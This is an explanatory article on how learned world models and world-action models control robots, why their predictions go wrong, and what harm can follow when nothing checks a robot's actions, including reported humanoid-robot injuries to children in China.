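# Safety checks for robots controlled by learned world models

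## How does a learned world model come to control a robot?

A learned world model is a neural network that predicts how a scene will change, usually given the action a robot is about to take. Engineers train it on recordings of robots at work and, increasingly, on internet videos of ordinary life, rather than writing the laws of motion into it. Laboratories have used such predictions to plan robot movements for years. More recently, companies have published world models that also output motor commands, and a robot running one typically carries out those commands without another program checking them. Runtime safety checks are meant to fill that gap by evaluating a proposed movement before or while the robot makes it, and stopping or changing it if harm looks likely.

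*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict; researchers apply the term to both video generators and the internal simulators of game-playing programs. For robots, the narrower definition in *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) is enough: a world model predicts the next observation, or the next state of the scene, given a candidate action.

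### Encoder, latent and dynamics

Suppose a robot arm has to move a cup from the middle of a table onto a coaster. A camera takes images several times a second, and sensors in the joints measure how the arm is bent. Predicting every pixel of the next image would take a lot of computation, and most pixels, such as those showing wood grain or a drifting shadow, don't matter for moving the cup. So a first network, the encoder, turns the images and joint readings into a list of numbers called the latent. Ideally, the latent records where the cup is, how the gripper is turned and whether the two touch, although no single number in it is labeled as any of these.

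A second network predicts the dynamics. It takes the current latent and an action, and returns the latent it expects a moment later:

$$\hat z_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t)$$

Here $z_t$ is the current latent state, $a_t$ is the action (such as "move the gripper 5 cm left") and $\hat z_{t+1}$ is the predicted next state. Feeding the prediction back in with another action gives a prediction for the step after that, and repeating this produces a chain of predictions. Researchers call the chain a rollout and its contents "imagined", because no robot has moved. Only the first step starts from a real measurement, which is one reason long predictions go wrong. To train the dynamics network, engineers have it predict the next state, encode what the camera actually saw next, and adjust the network to reduce the difference between the two.

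A latent can contain more numbers than the image it encodes, although it is usually described as compact. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a world model from Meta whose latent for one image is a 16-by-16 grid with 1,408 numbers in each cell, about 360,000 in all. The image itself, at 256 by 256 pixels and three colour values per pixel, has fewer than 200,000. The latent is compact in the sense that the encoder drops details, such as the position of every leaf on a tree.

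Zhang and colleagues point out that a world model is not by itself a controller. Something has to connect its predictions to the robot's motors. Engineers have found three ways to do that, which differ considerably in how much the predictions determine what the robot does.

### Searching over imagined actions

V-JEPA 2 takes the most transparent of these routes. After training the encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, Assran and colleagues froze it and trained an action-conditioned predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on under 62 hours of recordings from a laboratory arm. To set a task they show the system a photograph of the desired result, for instance the cup in its new place. A planner then looks for the actions $a_1,\dots,a_T$ that minimise

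$$\lVert P(a_{1:T};\, s, z) - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert_1$$

where $P$ is the latent that the predictor expects after those actions, $s$ the current position of the gripper, $z$ the current latent and $z_{\text{goal}}$ the latent of the photograph. The double bars add up the differences, number by number.

To choose an action, the planner draws many random action sequences, uses the predictor to simulate each one, keeps those that end nearest the goal, and draws the next batch around them. In one reported configuration, it drew 800 candidates in each of ten rounds, or roughly 8,000 for every action the robot took, and the computation took 16 seconds. The robot then carried out only the first action and took a new picture, and the planner searched again.

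This worked fairly well with the cup. In two laboratories that had contributed no training data, the arm picked up a cup and placed it correctly in 16 of 20 trials. People helped by supplying two intermediate photographs in addition to the final one. The schedule allowed 18 moves, and at 16 seconds of computing per move, one cup could take nearly five minutes. Assran and colleagues also capped each move at about 13 cm, because large moves were rare in the training data and the predictions for them were less reliable. The cap would incidentally have made the arm safer for bystanders.

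The later *RoboJEPA* (2026) uses the same scheme but trains the predictor on data from several types of robot. It still searches in latent space for the actions that end nearest a goal image. Harder tasks remain difficult. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026) reports trials on a real arm in which V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 24 of 120 attempts at six tasks, one of which required the arm to move a cup out of the way before opening a drawer. A newer planner built on the same world model succeeded in 64 attempts, after hundreds of practice episodes on the robot.

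### Practising inside the model

A planner that takes 16 seconds to run is too slow to balance a walking robot. The Dreamer family of algorithms, which goes back to *Dream to Control* (2019), does the slow computation during training. These algorithms use the world model as a simulator to train a policy, a separate and much faster network that maps the current latent directly to an action.

In the cup example, the arm would first make some clumsy real attempts. The world model, which includes a network that predicts the reward (a score for getting the cup onto the coaster), would learn from recordings of these attempts. The policy is then trained on imagined rollouts that start from recorded moments. A "critic" network estimates how much reward lies beyond the end of each rollout, and the training procedure adjusts the policy towards actions with higher predicted total reward. *A Tutorial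 on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains that the policy can improve entirely in the latent, without generating images or moving the arm.

In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) tried this on four physical robots without a conventional simulator. The rollouts were 16 steps long, and a single graphics processor ran about 16,000 at once. A four-legged robot that started on its back learned to roll over, stand and walk in one hour. A robot arm learned to pick balls out of one bin and drop them in another, reaching about 2.5 balls a minute within eight hours.

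After training, the policy chooses each action directly from the latest latent, 20 times a second on the four-legged robot. Nobody, and no program, checks what the world model would have predicted for that action. A flaw in the world model can therefore lead the policy to learn bad behavior during training and keep it afterward, with no sign of the flaw at run time.

### Generating the future and the action together

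The third route is the world-action model, or WAM, a single network that generates both the predicted future and the robot's actions. It has attracted most of the commercial effort in 2026. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented example, DreamZero from the chipmaker NVIDIA, which was built from an existing video generator with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). DreamZero takes in camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the coaster". It starts with random noise in place of the future video and motor commands, then removes the noise in a few steps until a short clip and a matching set of commands remain.

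Ye and colleagues describe the job as a product of two parts:

$$p(\text{video}, \text{actions} \mid \text{past}) = p(\text{video} \mid \text{past}) \; p(\text{actions} \mid \text{video}, \text{past})$$

where "past" includes the instruction and the robot's own position. The first factor concerns what the scene will look like, the second which commands would produce that footage. DreamZero learns both in a single network. The order matters. V-JEPA 2's planner begins with an action and works out its consequence; DreamZero in effect begins with a picture of the cup arriving on the coaster and works back to the commands. Its video is closer to a plan than to a forecast, and the robot follows it closely: most of DreamZero's failures were wrong videos faithfully carried out.

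NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 family works similarly. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* describes robot policies, built on the 16-billion- and 4-billion-parameter models, that can output both actions and a predicted video of what the cameras will see. Praxis-1, a 27-billion-parameter model from the video-generation company Runway, predicts video and actions together, according to Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026).

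The established alternative is the vision-language-action model, or VLA. It also takes images and an instruction and returns motor commands, but it doesn't predict what will happen. Its backbone learned to describe pictures in words, so in NVIDIA's example, it never learned what happens to a mug when the gripper closes. Unlike a planner, a VLA doesn't compare alternatives. A Dreamer policy also outputs only actions while it runs, but it learned from imagined trial and error, whereas a VLA mostly copies human demonstrations. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (Lu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a WAM as outputting a future trajectory in addition to the action sequence that a VLA outputs.

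In practice, the last distinction is not clear-cut. Some WAMs learn to predict video during training but skip generating it on the robot to save time. Learning to predict may well improve such a model's actions, but a safety check then has no predicted outcome to examine.

### Where these robots work

Lu and colleagues survey uses in manipulation, navigation and driving, most of them in research. Commercial use is at an early stage. When Runway released Praxis-1 for anyone to download on November 11, 2026, it named three partners that had been running the model on their own machines: Noble Machines on a legged humanoid, Standard Bots on an industrial arm and Ultra on a two-armed warehouse robot. The announcement gives no count of robots in service. Runway reports a 46.2% success rate over 1,200 episodes of the simulated benchmark RoboLab-120, which it presents as the best result for any world-action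 model. *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics* (O'Shei, 2026) relays Runway's report of a test on real hardware, in which the Noble Machines robot cleared an untidy pile of planks six times out of ten after thirty minutes of examples.

Success rates like these are tolerable in a trial with an engineer standing by. But they are a poor measure of safety, because an episode counts as a failure whether the gripper closes on air or a plank lands on someone's foot.

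### How far the hand travels between decisions

World-action models usually propose an action chunk, a short sequence of motor commands that the robot carries out before it queries the model again. Many systems execute only part of the chunk. In the standard procedure that *Commit While Futures Agree* (2026) describes, the model predicts $H$ actions, and the robot executes the first $h$ and then observes the scene again.

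Each DreamZero chunk holds 48 commands, which the robot carries out at 30 a second, so a chunk lasts 1.6 seconds. The model delivers a new chunk about seven times a second, and the robot always follows the latest one. A hand moving at 1 metre per second travels about 14 cm between chunks, and it may travel about 29 cm before it can respond to a surprise. If someone reaches for the cup just after the camera has taken its picture, the next chunk is based on an image taken before the reach, and only the one after that can account for it. If the model stalls, the robot could follow its last chunk to the end. At the same speed, the hand would travel 1.6 metres, which is farther than a typical tabletop arm can reach, so a single chunk can contain the whole movement towards the cup.

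The rate of seven decisions a second also depends on the hardware. Ye and colleagues cut the time per chunk from 5.7 seconds on one processor to 0.15 seconds on NVIDIA's GB200 chips, using a variant of the model that removes the noise in one step. On the older H100, their measures made the model 9.6 times faster, which works out at about 0.6 seconds per chunk, or 60 cm of travel between decisions.

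NVIDIA reports that Edge, the 4-billion-parameter version of Cosmos 3, produces 32 actions per inference (one run of the network) and has a control frequency of 15 Hz (15 times a second) on a computer small enough to mount on the robot. If 15 Hz is the rate of individual commands, as "control frequency" suggests, a hand moving at 1 metre per second travels 7 cm per command and 2.1 metres over a full chunk of 32 actions, which lasts 2.1 seconds. Whoever deploys the robot decides how much of each chunk it uses before requesting another. The larger version runs on a workstation beside the robot and exchanges images and chunks with it over a network, which adds a further delay.

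### What it means for control to be unconstrained

Saying that a robot acts with little constraint on its autonomy can mean that no program checks an action before the robot executes it, that nothing enforces limits on its motion, or that no person can intervene in time. A robot can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

The missing check is the best-documented point. In *WAtcher*, Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026) write that mainstream world-action models execute every chunk they generate "without a check" and that the training objectives never supervise risk. They have a stake in this claim because they propose such a check, but their description fits the systems above, which send commands from network to motors as soon as they are ready. One exception is the model described in *AWAM-0* (2026), which reviews the imagined outcome before acting and sends rejected proposals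 back for replanning.

Limits on motion, such as a top speed, a maximum force or a region the hand may not enter, apply whatever the model outputs. The experiments above included a few such limits for reasons other than safety. V-JEPA 2's 13 cm cap kept the predictions reliable, and Wu and colleagues smoothed the commands to their four-legged robot to protect its motors.

The V-JEPA 2 arm stood still for 16 seconds between moves, which gave anyone in the room time to switch it off. It also had a motion limit, but no check for harm. The planner scored each candidate action only by how close its predicted result was to the goal image, so a path that brushed someone's fingers on the way to the cup received no extra penalty. With DreamZero, a person can at best react to movement already under way, because no one can review seven chunks of actions a second.

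The task policy is the planner, policy or WAM that proposes actions to carry out the robot's task. A runtime monitor is a program that judges whether the robot is in or near danger while it operates, for example whether the cup has begun to slip. A safety filter acts on such a judgement by allowing, changing or replacing a proposed action. The fallback is what the robot does instead of a refused action, such as braking, retreating or following a backup policy. A miss is an unsafe action that the check accepts, like the swing that sends the cup off the table. A false refusal is a safe action that the check rejects, and many false refusals will keep the arm from getting the cup to the coaster.

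## Why do world models predict the wrong future?

World models often predict a future that looks realistic but doesn't happen. Researchers call this hallucination, borrowing the word from work on language models. If a model wrongly predicts that a robot will place a cup successfully, the robot may drop it, and a safety check that relies on the same prediction would accept the movement.

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares such predictions with real recordings. Its benchmark gives a world model the first camera image of an episode and the exact motor commands the robot went on to carry out. The model has to predict the rest of the video without seeing another real image. The 335 episodes show robots or human hands picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. Most last about two minutes, and about 40% of the attempts in these episodes fail. In one episode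 the real gripper misses the fruit, but the predicted video shows a successful grasp.

The models were much better at predicting the robot than the things it handled. Over the first 30 seconds of the episodes that people recorded with AgiBot's G2 robot, NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 out of 100 for the arm's position and 45.4 for the object's. All seven models tested did better on the arm than on the object. An arm mostly goes where the commands send it, so a model can draw it correctly by following them. But a piece of fruit moves only if the fingers touch it in the right place and hold on. In one predicted video, the arm stayed close to its real path but left open a drawer that the real robot had closed.

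These scores measure how far visual features lie from their real positions, so 45.4 doesn't mean the object was in the right place 45.4% of the time. A separate test used yes-or-no questions about the outcome, such as whether the gripper held the green cup. Cosmos 3's predictions averaged 53 out of 100 on that test over the same half minute.

### Too little data

Training adjusts a network to reduce its average error over the recorded examples, so common situations influence it most. When a situation has few examples, training does little to correct the network's errors there, and its predictions tend to resemble outcomes that are more common in the recordings.

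Hansen and Wang (2026) argue in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* that such gaps explain most hallucination. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks, ranging from robot manipulation to arcade games, and sorted its failures by where they arose. Sometimes the encoder and decoder got the scene wrong before any prediction began. Given an unfamiliar maze, for example, they could reproduce the player and the goal correctly but draw the walls of a different maze. Sometimes the dynamics network ignored the action and predicted much the same future whatever the robot did. A safety check using such a model would predict much the same outcome whether the robot braked or carried on. Longer predictions also contained impossible events, such as a ball in the game Pong jumping back into play after a point.

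Hansen and Wang found three signals that rise when a prediction is likely to be wrong, and none of them requires the true outcome:

- They turned the predicted latent into an image and encoded that image again. A large difference between the two latents suggests that the prediction lies outside anything the encoder normally produces.
- The model generates each prediction by removing noise in several steps, and they measured how much the result was still changing in the later steps.
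- They ran the same prediction several times from different random noise and measured the spread of the results.

Fast motion inflates all three signals, so the researchers divided each by the amount of movement in the scene. On about 9,000 held-out clips, each adjusted signal had a correlation of about 0.8 in absolute value with the quality of the predicted video, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. The clips came from all 200 tasks, so the correlation may partly reflect which tasks are hard to predict. On a robot, it is more useful to know which moments are hard to predict.

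The first attempt to reduce hallucination changed how often the model saw each recording. The 20 tasks with the most footage had supplied 26% of all frames, and the 20 with the least only 0.7%. Drawing equally from every task improved the predicted videos by 0.88 decibels, or about 18% less squared pixel error.

New recordings made a bigger difference. On ten tasks absent from the original training, the predicted videos were far worse than a frozen copy of the last real image. Hansen and Wang then collected 50 trajectories per task, favouring actions with a high re-encoding signal, and trained the model further on them. The videos became better than the frozen image, and the average score of a planner using the model rose from 0.276 to 0.325 on a scale of 0 to 1. Recordings of experts or of people playing raised it to 0.362. Fifty trajectories of random actions lowered it to 0.228, so more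 data is not always better. The planner scores are based on only three episodes per task, and Hansen and Wang leave open whether the findings apply to larger models or real robots. Better data reduced hallucination in these tests, which is a weaker result than the word "preventable" in the title suggests.

### Training on successes

Nearly all robot datasets contain few failed attempts, because people usually record demonstrations to show a robot how to do a task and have little reason to keep a fumbled grasp. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes existing datasets as heavily biased towards success, with few failures and few cases where the robot touches the wrong thing. In such data, when a gripper closes near a cup, it almost always lifts the cup. The model can learn that association without learning that the fingers must be on either side of the cup.

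The resulting success bias is large. *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) tested world models on failed contact and found that they barely outperformed a predictor that assumes nothing will move. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) measured optimism on 484 failed action sequences in LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. After ordinary training on the official data, 80% of predictions were optimistic. A safety check relying on these predictions could miss the failure in each case.

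CureWM, the repair in *World Models Dream of Success*, alters the actions in successful demonstrations by graded amounts. The researchers carried out the altered actions in simulation or on a robot, recorded the results, and trained the model further on both the failed and the successful attempts. Optimism fell to between 30% and 43% across four models. On a physical arm, the share of failures whose predictions resembled success fell from 90% to 33%.

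The type of failure used in training also mattered. With the same number of failures and the same training budget, training on altered demonstrations produced a gap of 0.124 between the predicted values of successes and failures, compared with 0.014 for failures from the robot's own policy. A likely reason is that an altered demonstration can be compared with a success that differs only in the action. *World Models Dream of Success* reports this gap as well as optimism because a model that always predicted failure would have no optimism but would be useless.

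Training on simulated failures helps models somewhat in predicting real ones. On the 300 real failure recordings in *Beyond the Happy Path*, it reduced the squared error of predicted video by about 15%, a 0.68-decibel improvement. But models can still predict the wrong future when a moderate share of their training data shows failures. The recordings that Duan and colleagues used to adapt models to the G2 robot already contained about 20% failed or clumsy attempts.

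### How small errors grow

Because a rollout feeds each prediction back into the model, any error comes along with it, and the model adds a new one. Suppose that a single prediction is off by at most $\varepsilon$, and that a difference between two starting states can grow by at most a factor $L$ in one step. The error $e$ then obeys

$$e_{t+1} \le L\,e_t + \varepsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e_H \le \varepsilon\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1}$$

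after $H$ steps. (For $L=1$ the bound is simply $\varepsilon H$.) The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same growth in the approximate form $\varepsilon L^H/(L-1)$.

Take a model that predicts where a cup will be and is wrong by 1 mm per step. With $L=1.2$, the error is at most 1 mm after one step. In the next step that millimetre grows to 1.2 mm and the model adds another, which makes 2.2 mm, and then 3.6 mm. The bound depends heavily on $L$:

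| Steps | $L=0.8$ | $L=1.0$ | $L=1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 mm | 1 mm | 1.0 mm |
| 5 | 3.4 mm | 5 mm | 7.4 mm |
| 10 | 4.5 mm | 10 mm | 26.0 mm |
| 16 | 4.9 mm | 16 mm | 87.4 mm |

Wu and colleagues trained their robots using rollouts of 16 steps. At $L=1.2$, the predicted cup could by then be up to 87 mm from the real one, almost the width of a coaster. If the model were twice as accurate, with an error of 0.5 mm per step, the bound would still reach 87 mm fewer than four steps later.

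Prediction errors can grow or shrink depending on the situation as well as the model. A cup balanced on its edge may fall or settle depending on a tiny difference in tilt, whereas a marble in a bowl ends up at the bottom wherever it starts. *SmallWorlds* (2025) found both patterns in simulation. One model, MoSim, had low error over short predictions, but its error grew exponentially over longer ones, while three other models deteriorated more slowly. In a task with a spinning object, the error eventually fell, probably because the object came to rest.

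WorldOracle shows the decline on real recordings. Cosmos 3's combined score on the G2 robot was 54.0 for the first 30 seconds and 26.6 for the full episodes. The full-episode score includes those first 30 seconds, so the score for the later minutes must have been even lower. The score of GE-Sim 2.0, the best model in the test, fell from 73.9 to 63.3. GE-Sim 2.0 had an advantage because its training included an earlier AgiBot robot. Its lead over the next-best model in the first 30 seconds shrank from 19.9 points on the G2 to 6.8 on a different robot, the YAM.

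A robot in use would not normally go two minutes without a new image. DreamZero receives one several times a second, which gives errors little time to build up. Compounding errors matter more for policies that learn from long rollouts, and for safety checks, which must look far enough ahead to leave the robot time to stop. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* lists several partial remedies and concludes that none eliminates the problem.

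### Changed physics and old images

A world model can also be accurate on its training data but wrong about the robot's current situation. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) gives the example of a robot sliding a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same motion may land the egg neatly or flip it over, depending on the egg's mass and how much oil is on the spatula, and the camera image may be the same in both cases.

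Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested a change of this kind in simulation. Their world model, DINO-WM, predicts how a T-shaped block will move when a robot pushes it. Partway through an episode, they made the floor slippery, so the block kept sliding after each push. The model's one-step prediction error rose to 2.79 times its normal level.

The model received the last three camera frames, in which the sliding was visible. But when Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the latest one, which removed all visible motion, the prediction error changed by less than 3%. The model had hardly been using the block's motion. It didn't need to in training, because the floor never varied and the block moved only while the robot was pushing it. Training on floors with different friction would probably fix this failure, but Khan and Šiljak expect the next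 unfamiliar room to differ in something else that never varied in the training data.

Outdated information can make a model's predictions wrong, just as changed physics can. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical robot approaching an obstacle that has gone out of view. If the model's internal state no longer includes the obstacle, the model predicts a clear path, the planner chooses it, and a delay in carrying out commands may leave too little time to stop. Even a perfect dynamics network would fail here, because its prediction would start from a state that doesn't match the real scene.

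### Planners that find the model's mistakes

The errors described so far arise by chance from the robot's situation. A planner makes them more likely to matter because it searches for the action with the best predicted result, and an action can look excellent because the model is wrong about it.

Suppose the model badly overrates one action sequence in a thousand. A robot choosing at random would seldom pick one of these. But V-JEPA 2's planner compared about 8,000 candidates for each action, so about eight would be badly overrated, and they would tend to rank near the top. The planner would then draw its next batch of candidates around them. Reinforcement learning researchers call this model exploitation, or "hallucinating value".

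Some planners adjust the actions step by step in the direction that improves the predicted outcome, instead of drawing candidates at random. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) points out that nothing keeps such a search near the expert behavior in the training data. The search can drift towards latents that the model rarely or never encountered in training, where the model's errors are large. The paper proposes correcting the trajectories that the planner produces and training the model further on the results.

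*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) compares these plans to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has tuned until a network gives the wrong answer. Here the tuning is an unintended side effect of the planner's search. In tests on two tasks, as a search like V-JEPA 2's refined its plan, the predicted cost kept falling, but the true cost stopped falling or began to rise. Giving such a planner more computing time can therefore make the robot's behavior worse even as the predicted cost improves.

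Limits on the search, such as V-JEPA 2's cap on the size of each move, reduce the risk. A world-action model that generates a single plan doesn't search this way, but it can still carry out a wrong plan.

### Comparing imagined and real futures

A world-action model predicts a future along with its actions, so we can check the prediction against what happens. Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) did this for two models in simulation in *Is the Future Compatible?* Cosmos-Policy generates the future and the actions together, while LingBot-VA predicts the future first and then infers the actions. After the simulated robot acted, they compared the predicted latent with the latent of the actual result. They call the agreement between these latents "action-state consistency".

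Successful episodes were more consistent than failed ones overall. A simple classifier using only the consistency score could rank a random success above a random failure 77% of the time for Cosmos-Policy and 88% of the time for LingBot-VA, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures overstate the method's performance because Ruan and colleagues calculated them only on tasks where successes had a higher average score than failures.

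On other tasks, such as turning on a kitchen tap, failures sometimes scored higher because the robot had stalled and nothing in the scene was moving, so a prediction of no change was correct. Ruan and colleagues call this background collapse. A monitor that checked only for mismatches between prediction and observation would miss this kind of failure.

The comparison also comes too late to stop the action it evaluates. To replace it with a check that runs before the robot acts, Ruan and colleagues had the model generate eight candidate futures and chose the action whose future was closest to their average. Success rose from 66.6% to 67.3% on one benchmark and from 90.2% to 93.0% on the other. The smaller gain is about eight extra successes in 1,200 trials, which could easily be chance. The method relies on averaging to cancel out the errors in individual predictions, which won't work if all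 eight are wrong in the same way.

### When an ensemble agrees on the wrong answer

Ensemble disagreement is a common warning sign of unreliable predictions. Engineers train several copies of the dynamics network, usually with different random starting values and a different order or selection of examples. Training pushes the copies towards the same prediction where data is plentiful, but they can differ where it is scarce, so a wide spread suggests that the model has seen too little similar data. Some safety filters use this spread to decide when to intervene.

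The weakness shows up if one splits each copy's error into two parts:

$$\hat z^{(i)} = z + b + e_i$$

Here $z$ is the true next state, $b$ is the error that all copies share and $e_i$ is the error specific to copy $i$. The spread depends only on the $e_i$. If three copies predict that a cup will stop 41, 42 and 43 cm from the table's edge and it actually stops at 30 cm, their predictions differ by at most 2 cm, but each is wrong by at least 11 cm. Copies that learned from the same recordings through the same encoder can share errors in many ways.

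Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found one way this happens. They studied the type of world model used in Dreamer on four simulated movement tasks, with an ensemble of five predictors. Starting from unfamiliar states, they had the model predict 50 steps ahead. The predictors disagreed strongly at first, as they should, but their disagreement soon fell to the level seen in familiar situations, while the predicted body continued to diverge from the true one. The predictions seemed to drift back towards regions of the latent space that the training data covered well, where the five predictors agreed about a situation that the simulated body was not in.

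The model also overestimated the rewards along its imagined rollouts, apparently because those familiar regions included a lot of successful behavior. A policy trained on these rollouts would be credited with too much reward, and the ensemble's disagreement would not reveal the error. In a comparison model that worked directly on body positions, predictions became unstable and disagreement stayed high. The evidence for the drift comes from two-dimensional projections of the latent space, and Berger and colleagues present it as an observation, not a definitive finding.

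Khan and Šiljak didn't see the same drift in DINO-WM, where disagreement kept growing over 50 steps. But the disagreement still became less informative, as its correlation with the physical error fell from 0.56 one step ahead to 0.22 by the fifteenth imagined step.

On the slippery floor, the physical error rose, but disagreement among three predictors fell to 0.77 times its normal level. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal episodes went off in 2% of the slippery ones. A change in lighting raised disagreement by 13%, even though it had no effect on the block's movement. All three predictors made little use of information about how the block moved, so the new sliding did not make their predictions diverge. Khan and Šiljak expect that a more varied ensemble would not help unless its members used that information.

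Their test covers one task, and its predictors had far less training than the published model. Still, it suggests why Hansen and Wang could predict hallucination so well with related signals. Hansen and Wang's clips came from tasks in the training set, where the main difficulty was scarce data, and disagreement responds to unfamiliar inputs. On the slippery floor, the same actions had different effects, but the images still looked ordinary. One measurement did respond to the floor. The difference between each prediction and the next real observation roughly doubled, but it could be measured only after the robot had moved.

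## What harm can follow when nothing checks the robot's actions?

A wrong prediction hurts someone only if the robot acts on it close to a person and nothing interrupts the movement. That could happen in a care home, where Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, imagine humanoid robots carrying coffee to residents in 2036. Suppose one of these robots has to lift a hot mug off a tray and hand it to a seated resident. A world-action model generates its movements, and no program checks them. An accident could unfold like this:

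1. The model's estimate of where the mug stands is slightly out of date, so the gripper closes on the rim instead of around the body.
2. The model learned mostly from successful grasps. It predicts a mug held firmly and generates the commands to lift it and carry it across.
3. The camera shows a closed gripper with a mug in it, which looks much like a good grasp, and the next prediction repeats the error.
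4. The hand moves over the resident's lap, and the mug slips.
5. The coffee falls 40 cm in about 0.29 seconds. A robot with DreamZero's timing could need just as long to begin responding to what its camera saw.

The motors carried out every command correctly, and once the mug slipped, no further command could have helped. A check would have had to act earlier, by testing the grip before the hand crossed the resident's lap. Moving the mug around the resident would also have worked, because it would then have spilled on the floor.

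Finding the cause of a failure afterward would be hard. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup, and points out that the missed grasp does not show the cause. The position estimate may have been out of date, the grip may have been wrong for that cup, or the robot may have moved too late.

### People struck by robots

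Forceful contact is the best documented of the harms discussed here. In November 2025, a humanoid robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face at a science museum in Xiangyang, China. Her mother described the surveillance footage to a Chinese newspaper (紫牛新闻, *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落 赔偿金额中未来美容修复成争议焦点*, 2026). She said a staff member steered the robot towards the children, and it took two steps forward and kicked while turning. The girl lost four baby teeth and still has a visible scar after five laser treatments. Her doctors can't yet tell whether her adult teeth will come in normally. A museum manager said the operator had misjudged the safe distance.

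A blow like this does its damage on contact, so stopping the robot afterward can't undo the injury. Stopping can still prevent a second blow or keep a hand from being crushed.

In the most widely seen case, a humanoid robot kicked a boy in the stomach during a martial-arts routine on June 1, 2026, at the botanical garden in Urumqi, in China's Xinjiang region. The robot was probably a G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536*, it was performing near children without clear barriers, and the boy's mother said he was not seriously harmed. The database lists the exact cause as not established.

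Engineers reportedly said that the robot was working "as intended". The phrase appears in the subheading of Prada's *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (2026), but the article neither names nor quotes an engineer. The Russian state outlet RT en Español reports in *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) that the parents complained that staff were operating the robot and that it was not autonomous. Gadget Review's *Robot Kicks Child In Stomach During Demo In China* calls the routine pre-scripted. Both could be true, since an operator can start a stored routine by remote control. In that case, the kick may have gone as planned, and the failure was that nothing kept the boy out of its path.

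Remote control is common at such shows. In 凤凰网's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), a park manager told China Newsweek that people with no experience can easily learn to operate a robot remotely. The same article describes an accident in Chengdu in February 2026 that looks more like a control failure. A robot about 1.6 metres tall left its preset path, moved towards the crowd and knocked over an elderly spectator, who was bruised. The article doesn't explain why the robot left its path. There was no physical barrier there either.

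Two more cases come from AI-written summaries in the incident monitor of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, so their details deserve some caution. In *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026), a dancing robot hit a child in the face with its arm in a shopping mall and carried on with its routine. In *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025), a robot kicked an engineer while copying a person's movements.

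None of these reports mentions a world model as the robot's controller, and no one has traced any of the injuries to a world model's prediction. This is only weak evidence that such control is safe, because few robots controlled by world models work near the public so far, and news reports of accidents seldom identify the software. The injuries also aren't evidence that world models are already hurting people. They show how badly a light humanoid can injure a child, and how often organisers leave out a barrier.

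### Dropped loads and falling robots

Robots in laboratory experiments often fail to hold on to things, as with the missed fruit in WorldOracle, but the injury that could follow is an extrapolation. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, give the hypothetical example of a humanoid that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table without recognising that the glass will slide off and break.

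The harm depends on what the robot is carrying and who is underneath. A robot can pick up a dropped towel, but it can't undo spilling hot liquid, breaking glass or dropping a plank on someone's foot. A spill may also leave it unable to continue with its original plan. Gao and colleagues list this among the basic difficulties of physical tasks, noting that a robot may be unable to repeat the last step after a failure and may need to recover, stop safely or get help.

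A legged robot can fall on someone. Prada gives the G1's weight as roughly 70 pounds, or 32 kg. If its centre of mass is 70 cm above the floor, a fall releases about 220 joules, as much as a 10 kg weight dropped from more than 2 metres. Anyone in the way would absorb part of that energy. Once the robot tilts past a certain angle, no step can restore its balance, so a prediction that comes slightly too late may be no better than none.

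None of the reports above describes a robot falling on someone. A robot can also be dangerous while it is trying to keep its balance. OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025), another AI-written summary, reports that Unitree's larger H1 robot began to thrash during a test in China and knocked over the computer controlling it. It attributes the movements to badly tuned software that was trying to rebalance the robot, and says the people present regained control only by shutting off all power. Cutting the power can stop a thrashing robot, but it will usually make a standing robot collapse.

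### Smooth movements and badly chosen goals

Some actions are dangerous even when the motion itself looks normal. Suppose a kitchen robot moves a knife from a chopping board to a drawer while someone reaches across the counter. The grip is firm and the path is smooth, and the same movement would be harmless with a spoon. A limit on force may not help much, because a blade can cut at forces too low to bruise. The robot's own measurements could also indicate throughout that the task was going well, so nothing would prompt it to stop.

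None of the injuries recorded above involved a robot with a knife. The kick in Urumqi is perhaps the closest recorded case, if the robot did perform its routine correctly, because a roundhouse kick is acceptable on an empty stage but dangerous with a child in reach. To catch such a case, a check must account for where people are as well as how the robot is moving.

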